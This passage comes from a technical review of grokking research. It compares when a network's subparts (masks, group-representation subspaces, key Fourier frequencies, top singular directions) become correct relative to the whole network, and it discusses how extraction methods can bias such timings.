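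The main experiment used addition modulo 67, with 40% of the 2,211 pairs in the training set. In the masked network, test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. Masks also shortened the delay in a transformer and on other tasks, including sparse parity and MNIST. The ratio of generalisation time to fitting time was lowest when the mask deleted 70% of the weights. Heavier pruning made the network fit its training set more slowly, so the mask did not simply speed up all learning.

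Minegishi and colleagues made a new mask every 2,000 epochs, and masks from before epoch 25,000 produced networks that never fully generalised. Such a network's performance corresponded to the original network's test accuracy at the epoch when they made the mask. The masks also changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was changing fastest. So with this extraction method, there is no sign of a fully effective part long before the whole network generalises.

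### Structure or size?

Deleting weights reduces both the number of connections and the overall size of the weights, and either could shorten the delay. To test the effect of size, the researchers scaled down a full network's starting weights until their overall size matched the masked network's, but the full network still generalised much later. To test the effect of having fewer connections, they used three established methods of choosing which weights to delete before training. None of these made the network generalise faster. The early masks are further evidence that having fewer connections isn't enough to shorten the delay, because they deleted as many weights as the late masks but didn't work.

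The test of weight size is weaker, because the researchers matched the size of the weights only at the start. Truong and colleagues found that rescaling the weights once, after the network had fitted its training set, changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%, because training soon returned the weights to their usual size. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, instead kept the weights small throughout training, in a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. The network generalised a median of 8.6 times sooner, even without any supplied structure. The mask experiments therefore show that the right connections can shorten the delay, but not that the size of the weights is unimportant.

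### Changing the mask but not the weights

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues froze every weight in networks that had memorised their training set. They then used an algorithm called edge-popup, which gives each weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the training loss. The table gives the average test accuracy for edge-popup, ordinary training with weight decay, and the two combined.

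| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a mask, weights frozen | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Train the weights | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Do both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

A memorising network therefore contains a subnetwork that is right on 92% of unseen questions, but this doesn't show that the memorised weights had already stored the rule. The first two layers alone have 57,500 weights, and the algorithm used the training examples to choose among a vast number of combinations. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues used the same algorithm to find subnetworks that performed well in networks with random weights. Choosing a mask is thus a form of training, and it was slower than ordinary training from epoch 1,000 onwards.

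### Prescribing only where a transformer looks

A smaller part may be enough in a transformer. Attention determines how much each position in the input contributes to the answer. For addition, it should ideally give half the weight to each number and none to the plus sign, the equals sign or the start marker. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) added a penalty that pulled a network's attention towards this ideal, while the other layers learned from random starting weights. On addition modulo 113, the network generalised at least as early as one with a full lottery ticket.

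Hidajat and colleagues attribute the delay to the order in which the layers learn. They proved that the training signal reaching the attention layer is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. If the later layers memorise the answers and the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100. Attention then almost stops improving until weight decay, which doesn't depend on the loss, weakens the memorised solution.

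Even with correct attention, the network generalised only partially when nothing controlled the size of its weights. The mask in the main experiment of Minegishi and colleagues must have supplied something other than attention, because their network had no attention layer.

### Groups and their representations

Jeong and colleagues calculated the part from the mathematical structure of the task instead of taking it from a finished network. Their tasks use groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. One element leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, each element has an inverse that undoes it, and the result of combining several elements doesn't depend on how they are bracketed. The numbers on a clock form a group under addition. The six ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, called S₃, where combining two rearrangements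 means carrying out one after the other.

A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. S₃ has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to everything.
- The sign representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 to those made from an odd number. Two swaps in a row give (−1)(−1) = +1, as they should.
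- The triangle representation places the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each rearrangement then rotates or reflects the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

The calculation needs only the trace of each matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal.

| Representation | Trace for no change | Trace for a swap of two objects | Trace for a rotation of all three | Are all six matrices different? |
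|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | no |
| Triangle | 2 | 0 | −1 | yes |

A representation is faithful if it gives every element a different matrix. In modular addition, the irreducible representations correspond to the wave frequencies of the rotation algorithm, since each frequency turns a number into a rotation.

### Calculating the subspace before training

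Each element enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that element's place, so for S₃ the list has six entries. Confining the network to a representation means replacing the list for element y with a new one, whose entry in place x is

P(x, y) = (d/n) × χ(xy⁻¹)

Here n is the number of elements, d is the number of rows in each matrix, y⁻¹ is the inverse of y, and χ is the trace from the table. (For representations with complex traces, the formula uses the complex conjugate.)

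With the sign representation, the new list has +1/6 for every element of the same parity as y and −1/6 for the others. All three even rearrangements therefore get the same list, and no later layer can distinguish them. With the triangle representation, the list has 2/3 for y, −1/3 for the other two elements of the same parity, and 0 for the rest. The six lists, one for each y, are all different and span a subspace of d² = 4 dimensions.

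Jeong and colleagues define a target subspace as one that includes all d² dimensions of each of its d-dimensional representations, which must together distinguish all the group elements. They prove that the symmetry of the task allows no other family of candidates. Renaming the inputs a and b as ga and bh changes the answer from ab to gabh, and only subspaces made of complete representations are unaffected by all such renamings.

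The main task used S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows. All are faithful except the two with one row, the trivial and the sign. The smallest target subspaces therefore come from the two representations with four rows, and each has 4² = 16 dimensions.

The calculation uses the group's full multiplication table, which includes the answers to the test questions. The researchers acknowledge this and use the subspace to diagnose the delay, not as a practical way to speed up training.

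### From 64,050 steps to 150

The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on 40% of the 14,400 possible questions. Twenty unaltered networks fitted the training set after a median of 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps (range 27,600 to 160,500) to reach 95% test accuracy. Ten networks confined to a target subspace, in both their inputs and outputs, reached 95% after a median of 150 steps. They didn't fit their training set until step 220, so they had no memorisation phase.

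The confined networks didn't need weight decay either. Without it, they generalised at step 200, while the unaltered networks failed to generalise within 100,000 steps. Minegishi and colleagues similarly found that a network given the right structure by masking 81% of its weights generalised without weight decay.

Other subspaces did not have the same effect:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Median step at 95% test accuracy |
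|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 120 | 100% | 100% | 64,050 |
| Target | 16 | 100% | 100% | 150 |
| Random | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% | never |
| Principal directions of a finished network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% | 3,000 |
| Half of the target | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% | never |

The principal directions are those in which a finished network's embeddings vary most. They worked less well than the calculated subspace because they included only part of the representation. With the 26 strongest directions instead of 16, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy and took a median of 500 steps to generalise.

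The random subspace is a poor control for the delay, because the network couldn't even fit its training set. A better one leaves the network free to use all 120 dimensions and changes only its starting point. Jeong and colleagues rotated the starting embeddings towards the target subspace without changing their size. They measured alignment, α, as the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the subspace. A random start has an alignment of about 16/120, or 0.13. The number of steps to generalisation closely followed

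steps ≈ 447 + 107 × α^(−3.16)

At an alignment of 0.4, this gives about 2,400 steps. Rotating the embeddings just as far into a random subspace did not shorten the delay, so the direction mattered, not just the concentration in a few dimensions.

When the researchers fitted this formula only to the rotated runs, it predicted 63,158 steps for the unaltered runs, close to the actual median of 64,050. This test is less demanding than it might seem, because the rotated runs included starting alignments as low as 0.14. Still, the four other formulas they had chosen in advance were each off by at least 29%.

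The result also held for other groups. On addition modulo 97, confinement reduced the median from 8,304 steps to 104. On S₆, which has 720 elements, unaltered networks took only 1,303 steps, so the reduction to 265 was much smaller. Confined transformers with up to twelve layers also generalised, usually far sooner than unaltered ones. In one pair of six-layer runs, however, the unaltered network generalised at step 5,500 and the confined one at step 12,500.

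Part of the effect is unrelated to grokking. When the researchers trained on small batches, unaltered networks generalised soon after fitting their training set, at 19,300 and 15,200 steps, so there was little delay to remove. Confined networks still generalised much earlier, at step 260.

A transplanted part can help much less. *Let Me Grok for You*, a 2025 paper, sped up generalisation on several algorithmic tasks by transplanting embeddings from a smaller network trained on the same task. When Jeong and colleagues tried this method on S₅, the median number of steps fell only from 59,250 to 42,800, not counting the time needed to train the smaller network.

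### What happens when the subspace is missing?

If the network receives only the sign representation, which encodes whether each input is even or odd, we can calculate its best possible accuracy in advance. In S₃, two even inputs can produce three answers, each equally often, so the best guess is right a third of the time. The same is true of the other combinations of even and odd. In S₅, each combination has 60 equally common answers, so the best possible accuracy is 1/60, or 1.7%.

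The trained networks closely matched this. With only the trivial and sign representations left, each of the ten networks answered 149 of the 8,640 test questions correctly (1.72%). This is slightly above 1/60 because of which questions were in the test set. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test in 163 set-ups covering 17 groups, and no network exceeded the ceiling for its own test set.

This experiment provides less evidence about the delay than the previous one. Jeong and colleagues removed every faithful representation of S₅, because removing one target subspace would have left others available. This left only two of the 120 dimensions, which gave the network too little information to tell its inputs apart. It therefore had to fail, whatever an ordinary network does during the delay. The researchers accept that the experiment tests the limit on what the network can learn, not how it searches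 for a solution.

### What the network contains during the delay

To see whether unaltered networks approach the target by themselves, the researchers split the logits of the twenty unaltered runs into two components. The generalising component was the best fit by a sum of terms of the form

w × χ(c⁻¹ab)

with one term for each representation, where c is a possible answer and w is the fitted strength. The memorising component was everything else.

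At step 10,000, the sign representation made up 96% of the squared size of the generalising component. It gives equal weight to all 60 answers of the correct parity, so it can't solve the task. The share held by the representation that the network eventually used grew about sixtyfold from its low point in the middle of the delay to the grokking step, but it overtook the sign representation's share only at the end of the delay.

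By step 45,000, the memorising component alone answered only 1.9% of all questions correctly, while the network's test accuracy was still 2.5%. This doesn't fit a simple account in which a strong correct component takes effect once the memorised answers fade. However, the memorised answers may still be present. If the sign narrows the choice to 60 answers, the rest of the logits only have to favour the right one among those 60. They could do this on the training questions without giving the right answer on their own.

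We can't use the split to determine when the correct part first worked, either. When c is the right answer, c⁻¹ab is the identity element, which has the largest trace. The form of the fit therefore guarantees that any faithful term with a positive w, however small, gives the correct answer on every question. The measurements do show that the correct term was very weak for most of the delay, unlike the part that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found with their new final layer.

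The embeddings moved towards the target. The median alignment was 0.545 when the networks generalised and later rose to 0.905. But eight of the twenty runs generalised fully and ended with alignments between 0.33 and 0.57, so a network can generalise without completely reaching the target subspace.

### Moving the embeddings in the middle of training

Alignment could rise during the delay without affecting its length. To test this, Jeong and colleagues paused the twenty unaltered runs at step 5,000, long after the networks had fitted their training set. They rotated the embeddings to an alignment of 0.7 and resumed training. In a second version of each run, they rotated the embeddings by the same angle towards a random 16-dimensional subspace.

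The networks generalised a median of 2.40 times sooner after the rotation towards the target, and 1.10 times sooner after the random one. The rotation towards the target led to earlier generalisation than the random one in all twenty runs. At step 30,000 the advantage was smaller, at 1.35 times against 1.07. Alignment therefore affects the length of the delay.

But it is probably not the only thing that matters. According to the formula above, a network that starts training with an alignment of 0.7 needs only about 780 steps, whereas a typical run sped up by a factor of 2.40 would still need about 27,000. The rotation changed the embeddings but not the later layers, which had spent 5,000 steps adapting to the original embeddings. Those layers may have slowed the network down, or training may have undone some of the rotation. Jeong and colleagues describe the delay as a "search for the target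 subspace", but this seems to leave out the time needed to replace what the rest of the network has memorised.

### Supplying less than the whole part

Both main methods require knowledge that is usually unavailable at the start of training. The mask comes from a network that has already generalised, so making it takes longer than the delay it removes. The target subspace requires a known symmetry and inputs that directly show which group element is present. If the elements were pictures that another network had to interpret first, the formula would no longer identify the right subspace. The formula is undefined for a task without algebraic structure.

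Howe gave the network a weaker hint by adding a term to the loss. This term pulled together the network's internal vectors for questions in the same group and pushed apart those for questions in different groups. Howe varied how the questions were grouped, and tested further groupings in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026). The table shows how many runs on addition modulo 97 generalised within 50,000 epochs.

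| Questions grouped by | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| No grouping | 10 of 10 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Same two numbers in reverse order | 15 of 15 |
| Numbers of similar size | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

The effect of a grouping depended on whether the features it encouraged were also useful for addition. Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it needs the same sines and cosines of a and b as the rotation algorithm does. Grouping by size needs different features, and it blocked generalisation almost as completely as random groups did.

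Even the correct grouping made generalisation less reliable than no grouping. Howe attributes this to a side effect of the extra term, which made the weights two to three times larger. Applying the term for only the first 2,000 epochs avoided the problem, and all ten runs then generalised, a median of 2.7 times sooner than without it. Grouping only the reversed pairs gave the same speed-up, and this requires knowing only that order doesn't matter in addition, not the answers.

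Howe also compared runs with and without the correct grouping while holding the norm of the weights fixed. At the best norm, about 45, both generalised equally fast. Each increase of 10 above that slowed the runs without the grouping at least 31-fold, but those with it only 1.22-fold. In this set-up, the grouping therefore helped most when the weights were too large.

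## Can a part become correct only after the whole network has?

A network can answer unseen questions correctly before a given part can do so alone, because its output sums the contributions of many parts, whose errors may cancel. This is the whole-first order, in which T_part comes after T_full. Simple arithmetic shows that this order is possible, but there is much less experimental evidence for it than for the part-first order. Several studies have measured internal changes that continue after a network reaches perfect test accuracy, but only one experiment comes close to measuring when a part becomes correct, and that part is half of a layer.

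### How five unreliable frequencies make a reliable sum

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the logits are the sum of contributions from five key frequencies. If each has a strength of 1, frequency k adds cos(2πkd/113) to the logit of an answer that is off by d, and 1 to the logit of the right answer, where d = 0.

At any single frequency, some wrong answer lies only one step from the right one on the circle, so the margin is

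1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

However, the wrong answer that scores closest to the correct one differs between frequencies. At frequency 14 it is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a multiple of 113. That answer scores badly at frequencies 35 and 52.

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
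| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The wrong answer that is off by 16 has the highest total of any wrong answer, 2.59. The five frequencies together therefore have a margin of 5 − 2.59, or about 2.4, more than 1,500 times the margin of one frequency alone.

Without errors, a margin of 0.0015 is enough for 100% accuracy. Suppose instead that every frequency adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every logit. At a single frequency, 16 wrong answers score within 0.1 of the right one, so that frequency alone is right on only about 7% of questions. In the sum of all five frequencies, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is small compared with 2.4, so the sum is right on more than 99.9% of questions.

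If the errors shrink as training goes on, the whole generalises before a single frequency does, judged by the same threshold of 95% accuracy. The sum reaches that threshold when the standard deviation of the errors has fallen to about 0.3, while a single frequency reaches it only at about 0.0006.

The noise in this example is invented. In a real network, errors at different frequencies may be related, and errors that all five share would not cancel this way. The example also treats a single frequency as the part. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the five key frequencies together were correct before the full model was.

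### How neurons with different phases combine

Single neurons are even less reliable. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses networks with 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input and output weights followed waves of a single frequency, and the phase of the output wave was twice that of the input wave. The analysis assumes that each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. Replacing ReLU with squaring in a trained network left its accuracy at 100%.

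A neuron's output weights are fixed, and the question determines only how strongly they count. Tested alone, the neuron therefore favours the same answer to every question and is right on one question in 23. Its contribution to the logit of answer c for the question a + b is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where w is 2π/23 times the frequency and φ is the phase of the input wave. The first term in the square brackets is the score that the rotation algorithm needs. The other two are noise, and one of them can be twice as large as the useful term.

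Both noise terms depend on φ, so neurons with different phases can cancel them. For example, four neurons could have equal strength, the same frequency, and phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. In the second term, 2φ is then 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the four contributions sum to zero. In the third, 4φ increases in half-turns, so the contributions alternate in sign and also sum to zero. Only the useful term is left, so if their waves are perfect, the four neurons together answer every question correctly, even though each one alone always gives the same answer.

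The reason for having several frequencies is that the factor in front of the brackets depends on the difference between the two inputs and nearly vanishes for some questions. For 8 + 5, it is 0.98 at frequency 8 but only 0.005 at frequency 4. A network that used only frequency 4 would have a tiny margin on this question, so a little noise could make its answer wrong.

When all 11 possible frequencies contribute equally, this factor produces two false peaks. For 8 + 5, the correct answer, 13, still has the highest logit, at 10.5 in suitable units. The false peaks are at 16 and 10, which are twice each input, and have logits of 4.75. All other answers have logits of −1.

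To test how much varied frequencies and phases help, the researchers built networks of 128 ideal neurons. With one frequency, the average loss was 1.64, compared with 3.14 for giving every answer the same logit. It fell to 0.60 with two frequencies, 0.029 with four and 0.00000003 with eight. When all frequencies were present but the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than with equal logits. The researchers did not train these networks, so the results show how parts combine but not when any part becomes correct.

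*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) had earlier given explicit weights that solve addition modulo 97 in much the same way. Their phases are random except for one constraint, which makes the waves for the right answer line up. The unwanted waves cancel better as the network gets wider. Extra neurons add copies of the same frequencies with different phases rather than new features. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed. Gromov attributes this to training, which adjusted the phases so that the unwanted waves cancelled better than they do with random phases.

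### Waves that improve after test accuracy is perfect

Gromov also measured how closely the neurons' weights followed waves during training. For each neuron, the measure is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier components of its input weights, after scaling the components so that their squares sum to 1. It equals 1/n if the weights are spread evenly over n components, and rises as they concentrate on fewer.

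The average over all neurons rose slowly from the start of training and sped up around the time of grokking. Its fast, steady growth began only after test accuracy reached 100%, and it then levelled off below the value for perfect waves. Jeong and colleagues found a similar late change in networks learning S₅, where alignment with the target subspace kept rising after generalisation.

Gromov measured late growth in the periodicity of the weights. We can't infer from this that a few neurons become able to do the task alone after the whole network does. Swaroop's networks of perfect cosine waves still failed on most questions when they had too few neurons, so a small group could keep failing however periodic its weights became.

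Periodicity can also rise in networks that don't generalise. Mehendale and Chopra tracked nearly the same measure in five networks trained on random labels and seven transformers that memorised their training set without generalising, and it rose in all twelve.

### How many neurons carry the algorithm?

A small group of neurons could also become sufficient late if a network first generalised with its computation spread over many neurons and later concentrated it in a few. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports when this concentration happens. The networks learned addition modulo 31 and had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The researchers measured the first of these layers with an effective neuron count,

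(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, the count is 100.

Under ordinary training with the Adam optimiser, the count was about 255 when the network had just fitted its training set. It had fallen to between 151 and 172 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and later changed by no more than 13. The concentration therefore happened during the delay, which counts against the idea that it came after generalisation in these networks.

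The task does not determine how far the concentration goes. About 84 of the 256 neurons ended up with very small outgoing weights, which the researchers traced to the size of each neuron's learning signal. In their networks, when this signal is weak, weight decay outweighs it and the neuron falls out of use. When they rescaled the signals to be equally large for every neuron, the final count rose from 154 to 254. Test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%, and the network still used the rotation algorithm. In layers of 2,048 neurons, rescaling raised the count from 332 to 2,046.

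Like Adam, seven of eight other optimisers produced concentrated circuits. The exception was Nero, which adjusts the learning signal separately for each neuron.

The spread can also change after generalisation. When a network that had already grokked with a concentrated circuit was switched to equal learning signals, its effective count rose from about 154 to more than 243 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. A network can therefore divide the work in very different ways and still produce correct outputs.

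Whether a network is concentrated or distributed affects which of its parts can pass a test. The researchers deleted neurons from finished networks, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights. The concentrated network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of the layer was gone, while the distributed network did so only until 20% was gone. A part made of the 100 neurons with the largest outgoing weights would therefore pass a 90% accuracy test in the first network and fail it in the second, although both full networks generalise. If the switch to equal signals has the same effect on a network that has already grokked, such a part would lose its accuracy while the whole network kept working.

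Distributed circuits had an advantage when the researchers deleted neurons at random or strongest first. Concentrated circuits adapted faster to a related task. After learning addition, they took 640 epochs to reach 90% on subtraction, compared with 1,540 for distributed circuits and 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. Much of this advantage came from the nearly unused neurons. In a separate comparison, removing them before training on subtraction raised the time from 652 to 1,204 epochs.

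### When do the weight matrices compress?

The number of directions in a weight matrix gives another way to describe the size of a circuit. Any matrix breaks down into separate directions, each with its own strength. Mehendale and Chopra summarised these strengths by the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is direction i's share of the total strength. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

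Researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 from 30 random starts. All the networks fitted their training sets within 250 steps, and 29 passed 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the layer of neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after a network passed 95%, whether it did so early or late, so the fall was tied to generalisation and not to fitting the training set. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank dropped by about 60% in networks that generalised and by 15 to 23% in those that only memorised.

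However, the compression began on average about 1,900 steps before the threshold, when test accuracy was around 34%, although 63% of the drop came after the threshold. The number of directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values fell mostly before the threshold. For the same matrix, it was 28 at 3,000 steps before the threshold, 16 at the threshold and 14 at 3,000 steps after it. Mehendale and Chopra link this narrowing to the cleanup phase, in which the memorising component fades.

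Neither measure shows when the strongest directions generalise. Effective rank doesn't involve accuracy, and the second count compares the reduced network with the original even where the original is wrong. So we can't tell from the count whether the strongest directions were more or less accurate than the full model before the threshold.

### Does forcing a low rank help?

If a network had to compress before it could generalise, limiting the number of directions from the start might shorten the delay. Mehendale and Chopra set such limits by replacing a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. This replacement changes how a network learns even when the product can have full rank, so they used a full-rank product as the control. The table shows how many of five runs generalised and their mean time to 95% test accuracy.

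| Limit on directions | Matrix feeding the neurons | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5 of 5, 14,100 steps | 5 of 5, 18,050 steps |
| 32 | 5 of 5, 14,350 | 1 of 5, 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5, 16,312 | 4 of 5, 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5, 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5, 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

Finished networks needed only about 13 directions in the first matrix and 8 in the second, so a limit of 16 still allowed the solution. But the limits made generalisation less reliable and did not clearly speed it up. The few shorter times in the table are averages over only the runs that succeeded, and in two cases only one run did.

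The control was essential in simpler networks with one hidden layer. Replacing the first matrix with a full-rank product, which served as the control, cut the time to generalise from 12,483 steps to 1,667. The network limited to 32 directions took 4,133 steps. It seems to learn three times faster when compared with the ordinary network, but it is about 2.5 times slower than the control.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. Their experiment supports this for limits on rank, meaning the number of directions. It is consistent with the results of Jeong and colleagues, who removed the delay on S₅ by confining a network to 16 particular dimensions. Those dimensions already contained what the task required, whereas a network with limited rank still has to find the right directions.

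### The nearest thing to a timed part

None of these studies chose a small part in advance and tracked its accuracy on unseen questions throughout training. Late changes in structure suggest that such a part becomes correct after the whole network does, but this is an inference. Mehendale and Chopra came closest to measuring it directly, in networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. At several points in training, they kept only the strongest directions of the first-layer matrix, left the rest of the network unchanged and measured test accuracy.

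The table gives averages over 15 random starts. The last column shows the accuracy with the 65 strongest of the 128 directions. Its first two entries are ranges inferred from the number of directions the networks needed to keep 90% and 99% of their accuracy.

| Step | Full model | Directions needed to keep 99% of that accuracy | Accuracy with the top 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 95.7% | 110 | below 87% |
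| 15,000 | 100% | 77 | 90–99% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 65 | 99.1% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 69 | 97.7% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 82 | 84.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 89 | 57.7% |

With a 99% threshold, the full model generalised by step 15,000 and the top 65 directions between steps 15,000 and 20,000, so with this method of extraction, the full model generalised before this part did.

But the result doesn't show that a small circuit finished forming late. The part contains 65 directions, about half of those in the layer, and the researchers chose that number because the networks needed that many at step 20,000. They also ranked the directions again at each step, so the top 65 differed between steps. The directions used at step 12,500 had an overlap of 0.84 with those used at the end, where 1 means identical, which is only slightly more than the 0.77 for random directions. By step 20,000 the overlap had risen to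 0.93.

The growing margin explains most of the improvement. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the full model's median margin rose from 0.105 to 0.470. If deleting the weaker directions reduces the right answer's lead by 0.3, the answer becomes wrong at the first margin but stays right at the second. Keeping the outputs within 10% required about 122 directions both shortly before generalisation and at step 20,000. This supports the explanation, because it shows that the outputs still depended on nearly the whole layer.

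After step 20,000, the top 65 directions became less accurate again, even though the effective rank fell from 114 to 104. The effective rank fell because the strongest directions grew while the others kept their size. But deleting the weaker directions now changed the outputs about twice as much, because the network multiplies the contributions of weak and strong directions together. The margin rose by only 30% over the same period, too little to offset this larger change.

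## Does the order depend on how the part was picked out?

How a part is extracted can make it look correct earlier or later than it was. Researchers may choose the part using knowledge of the finished network, test it on examples whose answers were memorised, or search so widely that the search itself learns the task. The result can also depend on what replaces the removed parts and on how accurate a part must be to count as correct.

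### Choosing the part with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues found their five key frequencies in the finished network and used them to filter copies saved thousands of epochs earlier. Nobody watching the run at epoch 5,000 would have known which five to keep. Some frequencies are slightly stronger than others from the start, which probably makes them more likely to become key frequencies. Choosing the frequencies from the finished network will therefore tend to reveal early traces of them, even in a network that can't yet use them.

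Nanda gives an example in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same work. The embeddings of a finished network form a circle when projected onto two particular axes, and the untrained embeddings already look "pretty circle-y" on the same axes. Nanda's transformer represents each of 113 numbers with 128 values, so even random embeddings would form a perfect circle when projected onto some pair of directions. Nobody fitted the axes to the untrained embeddings, so the resemblance does suggest that the starting weights influenced the outcome, but it doesn't show that the untrained network had a circle its later layers could use.

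Masks can introduce much more information from later in training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes networks with random, untrained weights that reached 80% accuracy on MNIST after the researchers deleted weights according to a mask taken from training. With random masks, accuracy stayed at chance (10%). Anyone who treated the masked network as a part would conclude that it could read digits before training began, although the information came from the mask.

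Choosing a mask could supply far more information than choosing frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, which is equivalent to 22 yes-or-no choices, or about as much information as three answers to addition questions modulo 113. The first two layers of the network that Minegishi and colleagues used have 57,500 weights, and choosing a mask that keeps 40% of them is equivalent to about 55,800 yes-or-no choices. Recording the answers to all 2,211 questions in their task would take only about 13,400.

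The best reply to the objection about frequencies is a measure that uses no information from later in training. Nanda and colleagues calculated the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value at each point in training. They report that the plots looked broadly similar. Swaroop also avoided using later information by reading the frequencies and phases from the same saved copy that the test used.

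Choosing a new part at each step creates another problem, because the choice itself varies. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying repeated sequences of words. Their method deleted a connection if doing so changed the model's output by less than a set amount. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections recurred in all three extractions from the same kind of input. Yet the circuits were 99.0 to 101.7% as accurate on the data used for the other extractions as on their own data.

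A part can therefore appear to change between two saved copies of the network when only the extraction has changed. To rule this out, researchers can extract the part several times from each copy and check whether the results differ more between copies than within each copy.

### Averaging over questions with the same sum

The key-frequency filter averages over the 113 pairs with each sum. About 34 of those pairs are training questions, so memorised answers can leak into the filter's answers to unseen questions.

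We calculated this effect ourselves for a hypothetical lookup table for addition modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs in its training set. On a training pair, the table gives the right answer a logit of 20 and every other answer a logit of 0. On an unseen pair, it gives each answer an independent random logit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Without filtering, it answers about 0.9% of unseen pairs correctly.

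With all 56 frequencies, the filter is exactly the average over pairs with the same sum. The right answer's logit becomes 0.3 × 20 = 6, while the standard deviation of the random logits falls to about 0.08σ.

Keeping only the five key frequencies leaves 11 of the 113 waves in a + b: a constant, and a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The right answer's logit falls to 6 × 11/113 = 0.58, and the highest logit for a wrong answer, the one that is off by 16, is 0.33. The noise is now about 0.025σ. The table shows the approximate accuracy on unseen pairs, allowing for chance differences in how many training pairs each sum has.

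| Noise on unseen pairs (σ) | No filter | All 56 frequencies | Five key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 99.9% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 85% | 7% |

A network that had only memorised could therefore score well on this test as soon as it fitted its training set. A real network's errors are not independent random numbers, so these percentages don't estimate the leak in any particular run. But they show that high filtered accuracy is weak evidence that the rule was present early, especially when the filter keeps all frequencies.

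The loss is a safer measure. With five frequencies, the lookup table has a filtered loss of about 4.2, not far below the 4.73 that equal logits would give. To bring this loss below 0.1, the right answer's lead on the training pairs would have to be more than 300 instead of 20. Filtering reduces the loss on unseen pairs by a factor of 12 at most in these examples. Balcells found that the key-frequency loss during grokking was at least 10,000 times smaller than the test loss, and the leak can't explain that gap. It could still have raised the filtered accuracy earlier in the run, when the restricted loss was high.

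Balcells found that the key-frequency terms had the same loss on training pairs as on all pairs, and took this as evidence that they stored no training answers. The averaging also weakens this evidence, because the filter gives the same logits to every pair with the same sum, so even a lookup table would have almost the same loss on both sets.

Averaging only over unseen pairs would remove the leak. The lookup table would then fall back to about 0.9%, while a network that had learned the rule should still pass. Another check is to keep five random frequencies instead of the key five. All frequencies are equally strong in the lookup table, so the random five would do about as well there. If the key five do much better in a real network, averaging alone can't be the reason.

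### When the search learns the task

Some researchers look for a correct part by adjusting a mask until the remaining weights give the right answers. Subnetwork probing, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes it, chooses the mask that minimises

average loss on the labelled examples + λ × number of weights kept

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small parts. Such a search is itself a form of training, so it can find an accurate part in a network that has not learned the rule.

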